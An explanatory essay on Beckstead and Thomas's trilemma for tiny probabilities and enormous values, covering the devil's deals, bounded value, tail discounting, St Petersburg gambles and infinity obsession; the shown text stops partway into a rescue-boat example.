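# Beckstead and Thomas's paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values

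## The devil's deals and the three-way choice

The standard way to compare uncertain options in decision theory and ethics is to weight the value of each possible result by its probability. Philosophers have long known that this gives odd answers when the probability is tiny and the value enormous. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) proved that any theory that ranks uncertain options must have at least one of three unwelcome features. A reckless theory ranks a minuscule chance of a large enough gain above any sure thing. A timid theory allows someone to turn down a gain of any size to avoid a slight extra risk. A non-transitive theory can rank A above B and B above C, but not A above C.

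Beckstead and Thomas's example is a series of trades. God gives a dying person a ticket good for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that is good for ten years and works with probability 0.999. The person accepts, and the devil offers a hundred years at probability 0.999 squared. Every further trade multiplies the years by 10 and the probability by 0.999. After an hour and 50,000 trades, the person has a ticket that is good for 10^50,000 years but has less than one chance in 10^21 of working, and dies that night.

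| Deal | Years of happy life | Probability | Years times probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 | 9.99 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.998 | 99.8 |
| 10 | 10^10 | 0.990 | 9.9 × 10^9 |
| 693 | 10^693 | just under 0.5 | about 5 × 10^692 |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | under 10^-21 | about 1.9 × 10^49,978 |

Each trade is hard to fault on its own, because refusing ten times as much life to avoid a tenth of a percent drop in the odds looks absurdly cautious. But someone who accepts every trade exchanges a certain year of life for almost certain death.

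A natural reaction is that the dying person should have stopped early, but nothing in the table marks the row where the trades go bad. *Tiny probabilities of great value*, an essay on utilitarianism.net, gives a tempting stopping point of ten billion years, with a probability still above 0.99. Stopping there would mean turning down a hundred billion years at a probability of about 0.989, on exactly the same terms as the previous ten trades.

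Beckstead (2013), *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, a doctoral dissertation at Rutgers University, introduced the devil's deals in chapter 6, with 10,000 trades that each multiply the chance of success by 0.9999. The dissertation gives the final odds as about one in 20,000, but this is a mistake, since that figure is for a factor of 0.999. At 0.9999 the last ticket would still work about 37% of the time, which is not obviously a reckless bet. The longer series of deals appeared in a working paper of September 2020, Beckstead and Thomas (2020), *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*. It was revised as Beckstead and Thomas (2021), *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, and the journal *Noûs* published the final text online in 2023 and in print in 2024. In the 2020 abstract, timid theories "recommend" passing up great gains, but from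 2021 they only "permit" it, which matters for the definition below.

The devil can deal in goods other than long life, so the paradox doesn't depend on whether a very long life gets boring. In a talk also called *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Thomas credited the main ideas to Beckstead and used the example of a machine that creates people with good lives. At first, the machine is certain to create 100 people. Each trade multiplies that number by ten and lowers the chance of success by one billionth of one percent, until the chance is below 1 in 10^100. Beckstead and Thomas write in the 2020 version that timidity looks unattractive for any good of which more is better and a lot more is a lot better.

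### The definitions

A *prospect* is a situation with different possible outcomes, each with its own probability. A *payoff* is the amount of some good gained relative to a fixed baseline. For the dying person, the payoffs are years of happy life and the baseline is death tonight. The proof uses only prospects that give a payoff x with probability p and the baseline otherwise, written here as "x at p".

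*Expected value theory*, the standard method mentioned at the start, ranks one prospect above another exactly when its probability-weighted sum of values is higher. If the baseline counts as zero, x at p is therefore worth p times the value of x. *Expected utility theory* uses the same arithmetic but replaces values with a *utility function*, which assigns numbers to outcomes in order to rank prospects. These numbers need not be proportional to how good the outcomes are. The trilemma doesn't assume either theory.

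*Recklessness*, one of the first two horns, is the view that for any finite payoff x and any positive probability p, however small, some finite payoff y is large enough to make y at p better than a guaranteed x. For example, a one-in-a-trillion chance of some vast but finite lifespan is better than a guaranteed hundred years. Most other writers call nearly the same thesis "fanaticism".

*Timidity* concerns "slight" losses of probability, and people may disagree about what is slight. Beckstead and Thomas therefore use a *standard of closeness*, a rule that settles which pairs of positive numbers count as close together. "Within 0.1% of each other" is one such rule, and "within a billionth of a percent" is a stricter one. They require only that closeness run both ways (if p is close to q, then q is close to p) and that every positive number have some small interval around it in which all numbers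 count as close to it. A theory is timid if, by every such standard, there are a finite payoff x and two close probabilities p > q such that x with probability p is no worse than y with probability q, however large the finite payoff y is. Since "no worse" allows a tie, a timid theory must permit refusing to trade the first gamble for the second, but it need not require the refusal.

Timidity requires more than refusing one of the devil's offers. Suppose someone's utility for a number of years is the number of digits in it. From about the thousandth trade on, this person refuses, because one more digit on top of a thousand is no longer worth a 0.1% risk. But they are not timid, because at every stage they would still take that risk to double the number of digits. They refuse the devil's offers only because the stakes rise too slowly.

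Finally, a theory is *non-transitive* if, for some prospects A, B and C, it ranks A above B and B above C without ranking A above C.

Timidity and recklessness each apply to one type of good and one baseline at a time, so a theory could be timid about years of life and reckless about lives saved. For a single good and baseline, a transitive theory cannot be both, provided that a greater chance of the same payoff is at least as good as a smaller one. If some payoff y with probability q is better than x for sure, and x for sure is at least as good as x with probability p, then by transitivity y at q is better than x at p, which timidity rules out.

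### The proof

If a theory is not timid, then by at least one standard of closeness, a bigger payoff can always make up for a slight loss of probability. That is, for any payoff x and any probabilities p > q that are close by that standard, there is a finite payoff y such that y with probability q is better than x with probability p.

We can start with any sure payoff and lower its probability in slight steps to any target, say one in a million. If a drop of 0.1% of the current probability counts as slight, this takes 13,809 steps, the last a little smaller than the others. At each step, we raise the payoff enough to more than make up for the drop. This gives a finite chain of prospects, each better than the one before, from the sure payoff to a one-in-a-million chance of an enormous but finite payoff. If the theory is also transitive, the last prospect is better than the first. Since the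 starting payoff and the target probability were arbitrary, the theory is reckless.

The step in this argument most open to doubt is the claim that finitely many slight drops in probability will reach the target. Voorhoeve and Binmore, in *Defending transitivity against zeno's paradox*, had raised this doubt about an older argument by Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin. In Rachels's version, a year of agony gives way to 100 years of slightly milder pain, then 10,000 years of still milder pain, and so on to 10^50 years of something quite mild. Each stage seems worse than the last, yet the final stage seems better than the first. Voorhoeve and Binmore replied that the steps might shrink, like Achilles' steps towards the tortoise. In the devil's case, the probability might fall from 1 to 3/4, then 5/8, then 9/16, each time halving its distance from 1/2. Every one of those trades could be an improvement,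 but no finite number of them would bring the probability down to 1/2.

In *Intransitivity without Zeno's Paradox*, Carlson traced the gap to the order of two phrases. "For every pain there is some small reduction that extra duration outweighs" allows the reductions to keep shrinking, so the series may never reach a mild pain. "There is some small reduction that, for every pain, extra duration outweighs" fixes one step size for the whole series, so it reaches a mild pain after finitely many steps. Carlson found the second claim as plausible as the first. The 2020 working paper similarly used one fixed percentage for every drop.

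The *Noûs* version uses its standard of closeness to show that finitely many slight drops in probability can reach the target. Suppose there is a hidden threshold at 1/2. The standard counts every probability in some interval around 1/2 as close to it. Once the probability is inside that interval, one slight drop takes it to exactly 1/2 and another takes it below. The closed interval from the target up to 1 is compact, so finitely many such overlapping open intervals cover it, even if their widths vary.

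A defender of the threshold can still insist that no payoff, however large, makes up for that last drop to 1/2. But this makes the view timid by definition, because however strictly we define a slight drop in probability, there is one that no payoff can outweigh. The defender also has to explain why 1/2, or any other number, should matter so much. Beckstead and Thomas think their argument has an advantage here over the pain cases, because probability has a well-understood scale with no natural line between high and low, while the structure of well-being is more obscure.

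The same argument applies to bad payoffs. At each step, the devil multiplies the years of suffering by ten and lowers their probability by 0.1%. Each step seems to make things worse, but the last prospect is almost certain to involve no suffering. A theory is *negatively reckless* if, for any finite span of suffering and any positive probability, some longer finite span at that probability is worse than the first span for sure. Someone who follows such a theory would choose 1,000 years of certain suffering over a one-in-a-trillion chance of some far longer period. A theory is *negatively timid* if, however strict the standard of closeness, there is a span x and there are close probabilities p > q such that x at p is no better than y at q, for every finite y. Someone who follows this theory may accept any increase in the length of the suffering in return for a slightly lower chance of it.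 Beckstead and Thomas think negative timidity is harder to accept than timidity about good payoffs. It is much less believable that the billionth year of misery adds very little harm than that the billionth happy year adds very little value.

### Bounded and unbounded value

Under expected value theory, the choice between the first two horns depends only on whether value is bounded. Value is *unbounded* if, for any finite payoff x and any number n, some finite payoff is worth more than n times as much as x. It is *bounded* if there is a ceiling on how much any finite payoff can be worth.

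Unbounded value implies recklessness. Given x and p, let n be 1/p and choose a y worth more than n times x. Then a probability p of getting y has a higher expected value than getting x for certain. Conversely, recklessness implies unbounded value. Given x and some n greater than 1, let p be 1/n. By recklessness, there is a y for which p times its value exceeds the value of x, so y is worth more than n times x.

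Timidity corresponds to bounded value in the same way. Suppose value has a ceiling, and let V be the lowest such ceiling. For any two close probabilities p > q, q/p is less than 1, so some payoff x is worth at least q/p of V. The expected value of x at p is then at least qV, and no payoff at q can have a higher expected value than that. With the devil's numbers, once the payoff on the ticket is worth 99.9% of the ceiling, no further trade is an improvement. If there is no ceiling, a large enough payoff outweighs any drop from p to q, and the theory is not timid. The same proofs work for expected utility theory, with "utility" in place of "value", and the negative versions depend on whether there is a floor.

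Under total utilitarianism, each additional good life of a given quality adds the same amount of value, so there is no ceiling. Combined with expected value theory, the view is therefore reckless about creating lives. The idea of a ceiling assumes that it makes sense to ask *how much* better one outcome is than another. Some philosophers, including John Broome, think that question is at best ambiguous and use expected value theory itself to define what it means.

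### Giving up transitivity

The third option is to reject transitivity. Beckstead and Thomas leave this option to Temkin, whose 2012 book *Rethinking the Good* is the fullest case for it. (Temkin also directed Beckstead's dissertation.) In a shorter article, also titled *Rethinking the Good*, Temkin (2014) argued that spectrum cases like the one about pain challenge transitivity. In *Vaulting Intuition*, a review of the 2012 book, Voorhoeve (2013) separates two of its claims. One is that how good a distribution of benefits and harms is can depend on what it is compared with. The other is that the many cases where intuition conflicts with transitivity are reason to doubt transitivity itself.

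The first claim could plausibly apply to the deals. Neighbouring deals have nearly the same odds, so the size of the payoff decides which is better, but the difference in odds stands out when the first deal is compared with the last. If different considerations count in different comparisons, we have no reason to expect the verdicts to be transitive. Handfield, in *Essentially Comparative Value does not Threaten Transitivity*, denied that this follows, since "better than" might still be transitive even if value depends on the alternatives.

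This option is hard to accept. In *Summary*, a plain-language account of the paradox, Francis asked how the deals could keep getting better without the last being better than the first. Someone who goes further and prefers the first deal to the last has circular preferences, so whichever of the 50,001 tickets they pick, they prefer another. They also seem open to a *money pump*. The devil can offer God's original ticket back in exchange for the last one plus a small fee, then begin again at deal 1, so that the dying person pays on every round to end up where they started.

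The money pump works only if the first deal is better than the last, whereas non-transitivity requires only that the last deal not be better than the first. Someone who foresees the scheme might also refuse to start. And the pump concerns choices, while Temkin's thesis is about which outcomes are better, so one could accept the thesis and deny that people must always choose the better option. Beckstead and Thomas do not argue the point at length.

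Rejecting transitivity would do damage beyond the devil's deals. Marginal Revolution's *Rethinking the Good, by Larry Temkin* (2012) suggests that without transitivity, economists should put less weight on cost-benefit analysis and on the Pareto principle (roughly, that a change which helps some and harms nobody is an improvement). According to the post, many economists find rejecting transitivity unthinkable. Nebel (2018), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Transitivity of Better Than*, objected more directly. Using a spectrum that mixes good and bad experiences, he argued that opponents of transitivity must accept that something good is worse than something that is not good. He took this to be impossible and rejected the spectrum arguments for that reason. His cases vary experiences rather than probabilities, so his objection may not apply to the devil's deals.

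Beckstead and Thomas are not inclined to give up transitivity, but they allow that becoming more confident in rejecting it is a fair reaction to their paper, since it raises new difficulties for timidity and recklessness and none for non-transitivity. They are right, but they looked for difficulties only with the other two, and the old objections to non-transitivity still stand. Beckstead had called the option "unsatisfying" in his dissertation. In the chapter after the deals, he nonetheless recommends, as a stopgap, using the reckless approach where its results are plausible and the timid approach where its results are. He acknowledges that anyone who does this will rank their options non-transitively.

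## Timidity: bounded value, risk aversion and ignoring small chances

The simplest reason to refuse the devil's next ticket is that extra years would add almost no value. Suppose, for example, that y years are worth y/(y + 100). Then 100 years are worth 0.5, and any finite number of years is worth less than 1.

| Deal | Years | Value | Probability | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,000 | 0.9091 | 0.9970 | 0.9064 |
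| 4 | 10,000 | 0.9901 | 0.9960 | 0.9861 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 0.9990 | 0.9950 | 0.9940 |
| 6 | 1,000,000 | 0.9999 | 0.9940 | 0.9939 |

This person accepts the fifth deal but refuses the sixth, however many years the devil adds. The fifth deal scores 0.994016, while any finite lifespan at the sixth deal's odds scores below 0.994015.

Serious philosophers, including Bernard Williams, have defended a limit on the value of extra years of one's own life. It is harder to believe in a limit on the value of saving other people, since the billionth person rescued gains as much as the first. Moving away from utilitarianism doesn't automatically supply a limit because, as Beckstead and Thomas point out, value can be unbounded even in theories that give priority to the badly off or count equality as valuable.

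### Risk aversion

People who think every life counts equally might still refuse the devil's offer because they dislike risk. A risk-averse person would rather save 10 lives for sure than take an even chance of saving 9 or 11. Expected utility theory represents this preference with a concave utility function, where each extra life adds less utility than the one before.

A concave utility function can still be unbounded. If the nth life adds 1/n, the total 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … eventually passes any limit, and the theory is reckless. The theory is timid if each life instead adds half as much as the one before, because the total 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … never reaches 2. So risk aversion leads to timidity only when it is strong enough to bound utility. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, notes that the standard axioms of expected utility theory require bounded utilities. Bounded utility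 is thus the orthodox view in decision theory, though it looks strange in ethics.

Some philosophers think a curved utility function is the wrong way to represent attitudes to risk. Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory uses a separate function r to adjust probabilities, rising from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. With the baseline at zero, a chance p of payoff y scores r(p)u(y), where u is the utility function. A cautious person might have r(p) = p², which gives a one-in-a-million chance a weight of one in a trillion. But if u is unbounded, some payoff has more than a trillion times the utility of any given sure payoff, so a one-in-a-million chance of it scores higher. Buchak's theory is therefore reckless unless u is bounded. Risk aversion can't explain that bound, because r already represents the person's attitude to risk.

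### Ignoring small chances

The third strategy is to ignore chances below some threshold. Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this in a letter of 1714, and the philosopher Bradley Monton named it *Nicolausian discounting*. Kosonen lists some proposed thresholds. The naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, roughly the chance that a 56-year-old man would die within a day, a risk that sensible people disregard. Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768, and Monton 1 in 2 quadrillion.

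The simple version, which drops every improbable outcome, fails because every outcome may be improbable. Suppose someone will live for a random length of time between zero and one year. Each exact length has probability zero, so no outcomes remain to evaluate. Even a 50% chance of ten happy years can be divided into many slightly different ways of spending them, each improbable. Whether that chance has any value then depends on how finely we describe the outcomes.

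Beckstead and Thomas repair the idea with *tail discounting*. A payoff is extreme if the chance of getting it or something better, or of getting it or something worse, is below the threshold. We rank prospects by their expected value given that the payoff is not extreme, and use the extreme payoffs only to break ties. For the random lifespan, this removes a small part of each end of the range and leaves an average of half a year. Finer descriptions of the ten happy years no longer matter, because the ranking depends on how good the payoffs are, not on how many ways there are to get them.

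### The raffle and the coin toss

Beckstead and Thomas's raffle is a problem for every timid theory that respects transitivity. There is a 0.1 chance that someone draws the golden ticket, which starts a machine that saves 1,000 lives. A timid theory might rank this at least as high as a 0.099 chance of saving any number of lives, however large.

Now we alter the machine so that it saves 10,000 lives but has a 1% chance of failing, in which case it saves 999. This looks like a clear improvement, because if the ticket comes up, the machine will almost certainly save ten times as many people, and at worst it will save one fewer. The next version saves 100,000, or 998 if it fails. After 1,000 such changes, the machine saves 10^1003 lives, or nobody if it fails, so the overall chance of saving anyone is 0.099. If every change was an improvement, the last prospect is better than the first, so the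 timid ranking was wrong.

A timid theory therefore has to reject at least one of the changes. Suppose, again as an illustration, that saving y lives is worth y/(y + 10). The first five changes are then improvements, but the sixth is not. It would save a billion people instead of 100 million with probability 0.099, but 994 instead of 995 with probability 0.001. The only loss is one life in an improbable failure, and the much larger gain is 99 times as likely. So timidity can't be defended here by saying that even a slight risk to an enormous payoff matters a great deal.

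In the coin-toss example, heads gives 10^10 happy years under option A and 10^80 under option B. Tails gives an hour of misery under A and an hour and one second under B. Suppose the value of 10^10 happy years is so close to the upper limit that increasing them to 10^80 adds less value than one extra second of misery takes away. Then A is better. If 10^10 years are not close enough to the limit, some larger number will be.

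The same problem arises if the ceiling is on utility. Buchak's theory could avoid it with a strongly risk-seeking risk function r, but would then imply that foolish gambles in ordinary life are worth taking. Tail discounting avoids the problem here, since neither side of a fair coin is improbable.

If value also has a floor, the results are worse. Kosonen imagines a coin toss that creates many unhappy lives on heads and gives one person a lollipop on tails. A second option creates far more unhappy lives on heads and gives two people lollipops on tails. If the outcome on heads is already close enough to the floor, the extra unhappy lives lower its value by less than the second lollipop adds on tails, so the second option counts as better.

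### Thresholds and long shots

Tail discounting goes wrong near its threshold. Suppose one option has a chance of creating 10^80 good lives, but that chance is a trillionth of a percent below the threshold. Tail discounting implies that this option is no better than one whose chance of success is two trillionths of a percent higher but which would create only a single life. Neither bounded value nor bounded utility has this consequence.

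A tail discounter will still gamble on chances just above the threshold. With a threshold of 0.00001 and unbounded value, they would give up any sure payoff for a 0.000011 chance of a large enough finite one. Tail discounting therefore gives little protection in the devil's deals. A tail discounter who values every year equally and uses Buffon's threshold accepts 9,205 trades, which leaves about one chance in 10,000 of surviving the night. With Monton's threshold, they keep trading until deal 35,214.

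Bounded theories also favour long shots of another kind, which Beckstead and Thomas illustrate with a case called "Lingering doubt". The people of a utopia have good records of an equally happy past, but their historians can't quite rule out that an earlier generation forged the records to hide a terrible history. One policy would modestly benefit everyone alive if the past was good, as it almost certainly was. Another would give a similar benefit to a few people, and only if the records were forged. If the past was good, the world's total value is already so close to the upper bound that benefiting everyone adds almost nothing. If the past was terrible, the total is far enough below the bound that benefiting a few people can add much more, so a bounded theory can rank the second policy higher.

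Every timid theory must refuse some trade like the devil's and, if it is transitive, reject some change to the raffle machine. Its rankings must also depend on things nobody can affect, such as lives in distant galaxies. The timid theories surveyed here also lead to extreme risk aversion and odd long shots, but Beckstead and Thomas leave open whether another timid theory could avoid those two problems. They think finding one would be an important formal achievement.

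### Better for no one

Kosonen found another problem for anyone who combines bounded utility with an additive view of value, such as total utilitarianism. On an additive view, one outcome is better than another if it contains more total well-being. If total well-being has no limit, utility must level off as the total grows.

To illustrate one of her cases with made-up numbers, suppose that a total well-being of W has utility W/(W + 100), and that the same formula gives the value for Alice of her own well-being. Safe gives her 100 units of well-being for certain. Risky gives her either 300 or 50, with equal probability. Safe has an expected value of 0.5 for Alice and Risky about 0.54, so Risky is better for her.

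Now suppose there is also a large group of people whom the choice does not affect. If the coin lands on Alice's winning side, they have 10,000 units of well-being in total. Otherwise, they have neutral lives that add nothing to the total. Alice's possible gain of 200 now comes on top of a large total and adds only about 0.0002 to overall utility, while her possible loss of 50 still subtracts about 0.17. The theory therefore ranks Safe above Risky, although Safe is worse for Alice and better for no one.

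Kosonen proved that some such case must arise whatever Alice's attitude to risk, as long as overall utility has a ceiling and a floor. Such cases violate *ex ante Pareto*, the principle that a prospect is better overall if it is better for someone and at least as good for everyone else. Kosonen argues that ignoring small chances violates the principle too, so these cases give no reason to prefer that approach.

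### Barrett's defence

*In Defence of Moderation* (Barrett 2024) argues that we have little reason to accept recklessness, without relying on a ceiling on value. Suppose a charity is certain to save 1,000 lives, while a research project has a 90% chance of producing 10^27 happy lives. If the world is already close to the ceiling, a bounded theory can favour the charity, even though the complaint against recklessness was about tiny chances, not chances of 90%. Barrett therefore prefers to ignore small chances, which also avoids the verdicts on the coin toss and "Lingering doubt".

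Barrett answers the devil's series of deals by saying that the threshold is vague. Removing one grain from a heap of sand never seems to stop it being a heap, but removing enough grains does. Likewise, no single drop of 0.1% seems to make a chance negligible, but 50,000 such drops do. Barrett accepts that a large enough payoff can make up for a slight loss of probability when both probabilities are non-negligible, but denies this when the lower one is negligible. Beckstead and Thomas had allowed in a footnote that a vague threshold might ease the problem of long shots.

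Vagueness explains why no trade looks like the one to refuse, and it means we don't have to defend a figure like Condorcet's. But it doesn't answer the raffle. Suppose the chance of drawing the golden ticket is just above the threshold, so that a 1% failure rate brings the chance of the larger payoff just below it. A tail discounter then counts only the 999 people that the 10,000-person machine saves when it fails, and so prefers the machine that saves 1,000. Vagueness may make it unclear which raffle has this result, but if none did, the theory would not be timid, and by the trilemma it would have to be reckless or non-transitive.

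Barrett raises another difficulty himself. If the research now has only a 10^-18 chance of producing the 10^27 lives, a tail discounter gives to the charity. But suppose there is also a 1% chance that 10^27 lives will exist whatever anyone does. The total probability of that payoff is just over 1%, so it is no longer extreme, and the tail discounter funds the research. (Tarsney's *Against Anti-Fanaticism* (2023) makes a similar point against bounded utility.) Barrett therefore leans towards *difference-making discounting*, which applies tail discounting to the difference an option makes to the status quo. On this view the research is negligible again, because it has only a 10^-18 chance of making any difference.

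The drawback is that preferences can run in a circle as the status quo changes. Barrett's example treats a 5% chance as negligible, which he admits is implausible. Someone who is certain to receive a million dollars will pay a little to swap this for a 95% chance of the million plus a sure $50, because they ignore the 5% chance of losing the million. They now compare further offers with their new position, so they pay again for a 90% chance plus a sure $100. They then pay a third time to get the certain million back, because it would raise their chance by 10 percentage points, which is too much to ignore.

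The devil's money pump works on such a person too, and Barrett concedes that vagueness does not prevent it. On his preferred view, the ranking of options is transitive only while the status quo stays fixed. Cibinel (2023), in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting*, had argued that discounters face this choice between reaching reckless verdicts themselves and having cyclic preferences.

Barrett replies that reckless theories are open to money pumps too, and that these pumps, which involve St Petersburg gambles, can make an agent lose any finite amount. He grants that no theory in this area is wholly satisfactory and bases his case on how timid and reckless theories compare. That is a fair reply to the money pumps, but it doesn't answer the raffle, because expected value theory with unbounded value, the standard reckless theory, counts every change to the machine as an improvement.

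## Recklessness and the St Petersburg gamble

Reckless theories can handle the raffle, but they have trouble with prospects that have infinitely many possible outcomes. The best known is the *St Petersburg gamble*, which Nicolaus Bernoulli introduced in 1713, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands tails. The gamble pays 2 units if the first tails comes on the first toss, 4 if it comes on the second, 8 if it comes on the third, and so on. The first tails comes on toss n with probability 1/2^n and pays 2^n, so each possible result adds 1 to the expected value, which is therefore infinite.

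If the gamble pays in money, it is easy to explain why nobody would pay a fortune to play. Daniel Bernoulli, Nicolaus's cousin, pointed out in 1738 that a thousand ducats matter less to a rich man than to a pauper. But the puzzle returns if the gamble pays in utility and utility is unbounded, a point Beckstead and Thomas trace to Karl Menger in 1934.

Infinite expected values are hard to compare. Mark Colyvan's "Petrograd" gamble pays one unit more than the St Petersburg gamble however the coin lands, so it is presumably better, yet both have infinite expected value. A more basic problem is that the St Petersburg gamble is better than anything it can pay. This follows even without assigning the gamble an infinite value. A version that stops after 1,000 tosses, and pays nothing if tails has not come up by then, has an expected value of exactly 1,000 units. The full gamble pays at least as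 much whatever happens, so it is at least as good as a sure 1,000 units. Allowing more tosses gives the same result for any larger number. Since the gamble always pays a finite amount, anyone who plays it is certain to receive something worse than the gamble itself.

### The generalised gamble

Beckstead and Thomas show that recklessness leads to a similar problem even without expected utility theory, given two dominance principles. *Outcome-outcome dominance* is the principle that if prospect A's outcome would be at least as good as prospect B's no matter what happens, then A is at least as good as B. *Prospect-outcome dominance* is the principle that if prospect A is better than every possible outcome of prospect B, then A is better than B.

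We start with any payoff x_0. By recklessness, there is a payoff x_1 such that a 1/2 chance of x_1 is better than x_0 for sure. Likewise, a 1/4 chance of some payoff x_2 is better than x_1 for sure, a 1/8 chance of some x_3 is better than x_2 for sure, and so on. The *generalised St Petersburg gamble* gives a 1/2^n chance of x_n, for every n ≥ 1.

For example, suppose a theory ranks prospects by the expected number of lives saved, and start with saving one life for sure. A 1/2 chance of saving 2 people is only equally good, so let x_1 be 3 to make the gamble better. A 1/4 chance of saving 12 is as good as saving 3 for sure, so let x_2 be 13. A 1/8 chance of saving 104 is as good as saving 13 for sure, so let x_3 be 105.

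| n | Probability | Lives saved | Probability times lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 13 | 3.25 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 105 | 13.125 |
| 4 | 1/16 | 1,681 | 105.06 |
| 5 | 1/32 | 53,793 | 1,681.03 |

The third row alone is a 1/8 chance of saving 105 people and otherwise nobody. The whole gamble saves the same 105 people in that case and at least three people in every other case, so by outcome-outcome dominance it is at least as good as the third row alone. Since the third row alone is better than saving 13 people for sure, the whole gamble is too. The same argument with the fourth row shows that the gamble is better than saving 105 people for sure, with the fifth that it is better than saving 1,681, and so on without end. The gamble is therefore better than every one of its possible outcomes. By prospect-outcome dominance, it would then have to be better than itself, which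 is impossible.

The table uses an expected value theory, but any reckless theory that respects transitivity must reject one of the two dominance principles. Transitivity here means transitivity of "at least as good as", which is a slightly stronger condition than the one in the trilemma. Timid theories with bounded value avoid the problem because at some row no payoff is good enough to continue.

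### Which principle to give up

Beckstead and Thomas find both principles compelling, but outcome-outcome dominance more so, so a reckless theorist would do better to drop prospect-outcome dominance. The drawback of doing so is clearest with two independent St Petersburg gambles, A and B. Whatever the outcome of B, its owner would want to exchange the winnings for A, even though A is no better than B. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne accept consequences of this kind, and hold that rationality does not always require choosing a dominant option in infinite cases.

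Another reply is that nobody could face such a gamble. Richard Jeffrey argued in 1965 that anyone who offers it is lying, because nobody has an unlimited bank. Goodsell (2023), in *Unbounded Utility*, answers that the bank doesn't have to be reliable, because the expected value is still infinite if the chance of getting paid shrinks slowly enough as the debt grows. For example, if a prize due on toss n had a 1/n chance of being paid, the expected value would be 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit.

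Goodsell's main concern is a sharper puzzle, a version of the two-envelope paradox. Suppose one St Petersburg gamble starts from the first toss of a coin and another starts from the second toss of the same coin. They give the same payoffs with the same probabilities, so they seem equally good. But suppose we learn that the second gamble's first tails came on its nth toss, so that it pays 2^n. The first gamble pays 2 if the opening toss was tails and 2^(n+1) if it was heads, for an average of 2^n + 1. The first gamble therefore looks better whatever n is, so it seems we should prefer it even before learning n.

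Goodsell rejects the last step, which relies on *Countable Sure-Thing*, the principle that if one prospect is better than another in each of infinitely many cases that cover all the possibilities, then it is better overall. The remaining theory, DTU, keeps transitivity and outcome-outcome dominance, makes any two prospects comparable, and still allows this kind of reasoning when the number of cases is finite.

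Goodsell proved that DTU is consistent with unbounded utility. The core of the proof is a ranking that treats every utility above some cap t as t, and every utility below −t as −t. This makes the expected utility finite, even for the St Petersburg gamble. One prospect ranks at least as high as another if its capped expected utility is at least as high for every large enough t. This leaves some pairs unranked, so the proof uses a further construction from set theory to rank them. The journal *Noûs* published this part of the dissertation as *Decision theory unbound* (2024).

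The proof shows that recklessness does not lead to contradiction if we choose our other principles carefully. But it also casts doubt on standard reasoning about infinite gambles. A gamble that pays n with probability 1/2^n has an expected utility of exactly 2, but every capped version falls slightly short of 2, so the capped ranking puts the gamble below a sure 2. DTU is compatible with ranking such gambles by expected utility but does not require it. Goodsell thinks we should not extend DTU in this way, because the natural argument for doing so uses Countable Sure-Thing.

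### Infinity obsession

Giving up prospect-outcome dominance does not solve another problem, *infinity obsession*, which is the view that any chance of an infinite payoff, however small, is better than any guaranteed finite payoff. Pascal's wager has this form, with eternity in heaven as the infinite payoff.

Suppose a reckless person can have a billion happy years for sure. By recklessness, a one-in-a-trillion chance of some longer but finite happy life is better. By outcome-outcome dominance, a one-in-a-trillion chance of living happily forever is at least as good as that chance, so by transitivity it is better than the sure billion years. The same argument works for any finite payoff and any positive probability, so a reckless theory that satisfies outcome-outcome dominance and transitivity is infinity-obsessed.

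Infinity obsession is more extreme than recklessness. Whether a reckless person gambles on a particular finite prize still depends on its probability. An infinity-obsessed person gives up on an infinite prize only if they become certain it is impossible.

With one more assumption, finite payoffs stop mattering even when both options offer a chance of an infinite one. Suppose option A has a 2% chance of an infinite payoff and otherwise gives nothing. Option B has a 1% chance of the same payoff and otherwise gives a billion happy years, and A gives the infinite payoff whenever B does. In the 1% of cases where both give it, they are equally good. In the other 99%, B gives a billion years for sure and A gives a 1/99 chance of the infinite payoff, which infinity obsession ranks higher. It seems to follow that A is better overall. The extra assumption behind this step is *eventwise dominance*,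 the principle that A is better than B if it is at least as good supposing that some claim is true, and better supposing that the claim is false. Beckstead and Thomas call the general conclusion *generalised infinity obsession*.

A similar obsession, *St Petersburg obsession*, does not require infinite payoffs. It is the view that any chance of playing a generalised St Petersburg gamble is better than any finite payoff for sure. For any number of lives saved for sure, a one-in-a-million chance of saving some larger number is better. The gamble in the table is better than saving that larger number for sure, so a one-in-a-million chance of playing it is better still.

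Current cosmology does not rule out infinite payoffs, and it is hard to claim that anything we do has exactly zero effect on their probability. Infinity-obsessed people might therefore have to devote all their resources to raising that probability, or be unable to decide what to do because they cannot estimate it. Even if they acted much as they would in pursuit of finite value, their reasons would differ. Their main reason not to smoke might be the chance of living until someone discovers how to provide infinite value, with the misery of lung cancer a minor consideration.

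In Beckstead and Thomas's case "Infinite research vs. utopia", our descendants have reached the limits of technology and are very confident that an infinite payoff is impossible. They are right, but not certain. They can spend their vast resources on a finite utopia or on research into infinite payoffs. If they are infinity-obsessed, they will probably spend nearly everything on the research. Each failure will make them more confident that it is hopeless, but they will carry on unless they become completely certain.

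### A rescue argument for recklessness

Defenders of recklessness can question the intuitions against it. Beckstead and Thomas suggest that people may be unable to grasp arbitrarily large payoffs. In practice, someone who hears of a tiny chance of a vast prize should also wonder whether they are being tricked or hallucinating.

Kowalczyk, in *Saving Fanaticism*, adds that small errors in tiny probabilities matter a great deal. Suppose a reliable expert says that a donation has a 1 in 80 quadrillion chance of saving 100 quadrillion lives. If the expert's estimate could be off by 1 in 100 quadrillion, the expected number of lives saved could be anywhere from 0.25 to 2.25. Even a reckless person should then be unsure whether donating is better than saving one life for certain. This helps explain our unease about particular long shots, but it does not help with the generalised gamble, where the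 probabilities are exact.

Kowalczyk also gives an argument for recklessness about saving lives that does not use a series of trades. In the example, a volcano threatens two islands, and a rescue boat can head for only one. The small island has one inhabitant, and the boat is certain to reach it. The large island has four, but there is only a 1/3 probability that the sea is calm enough for the boat to reach it.

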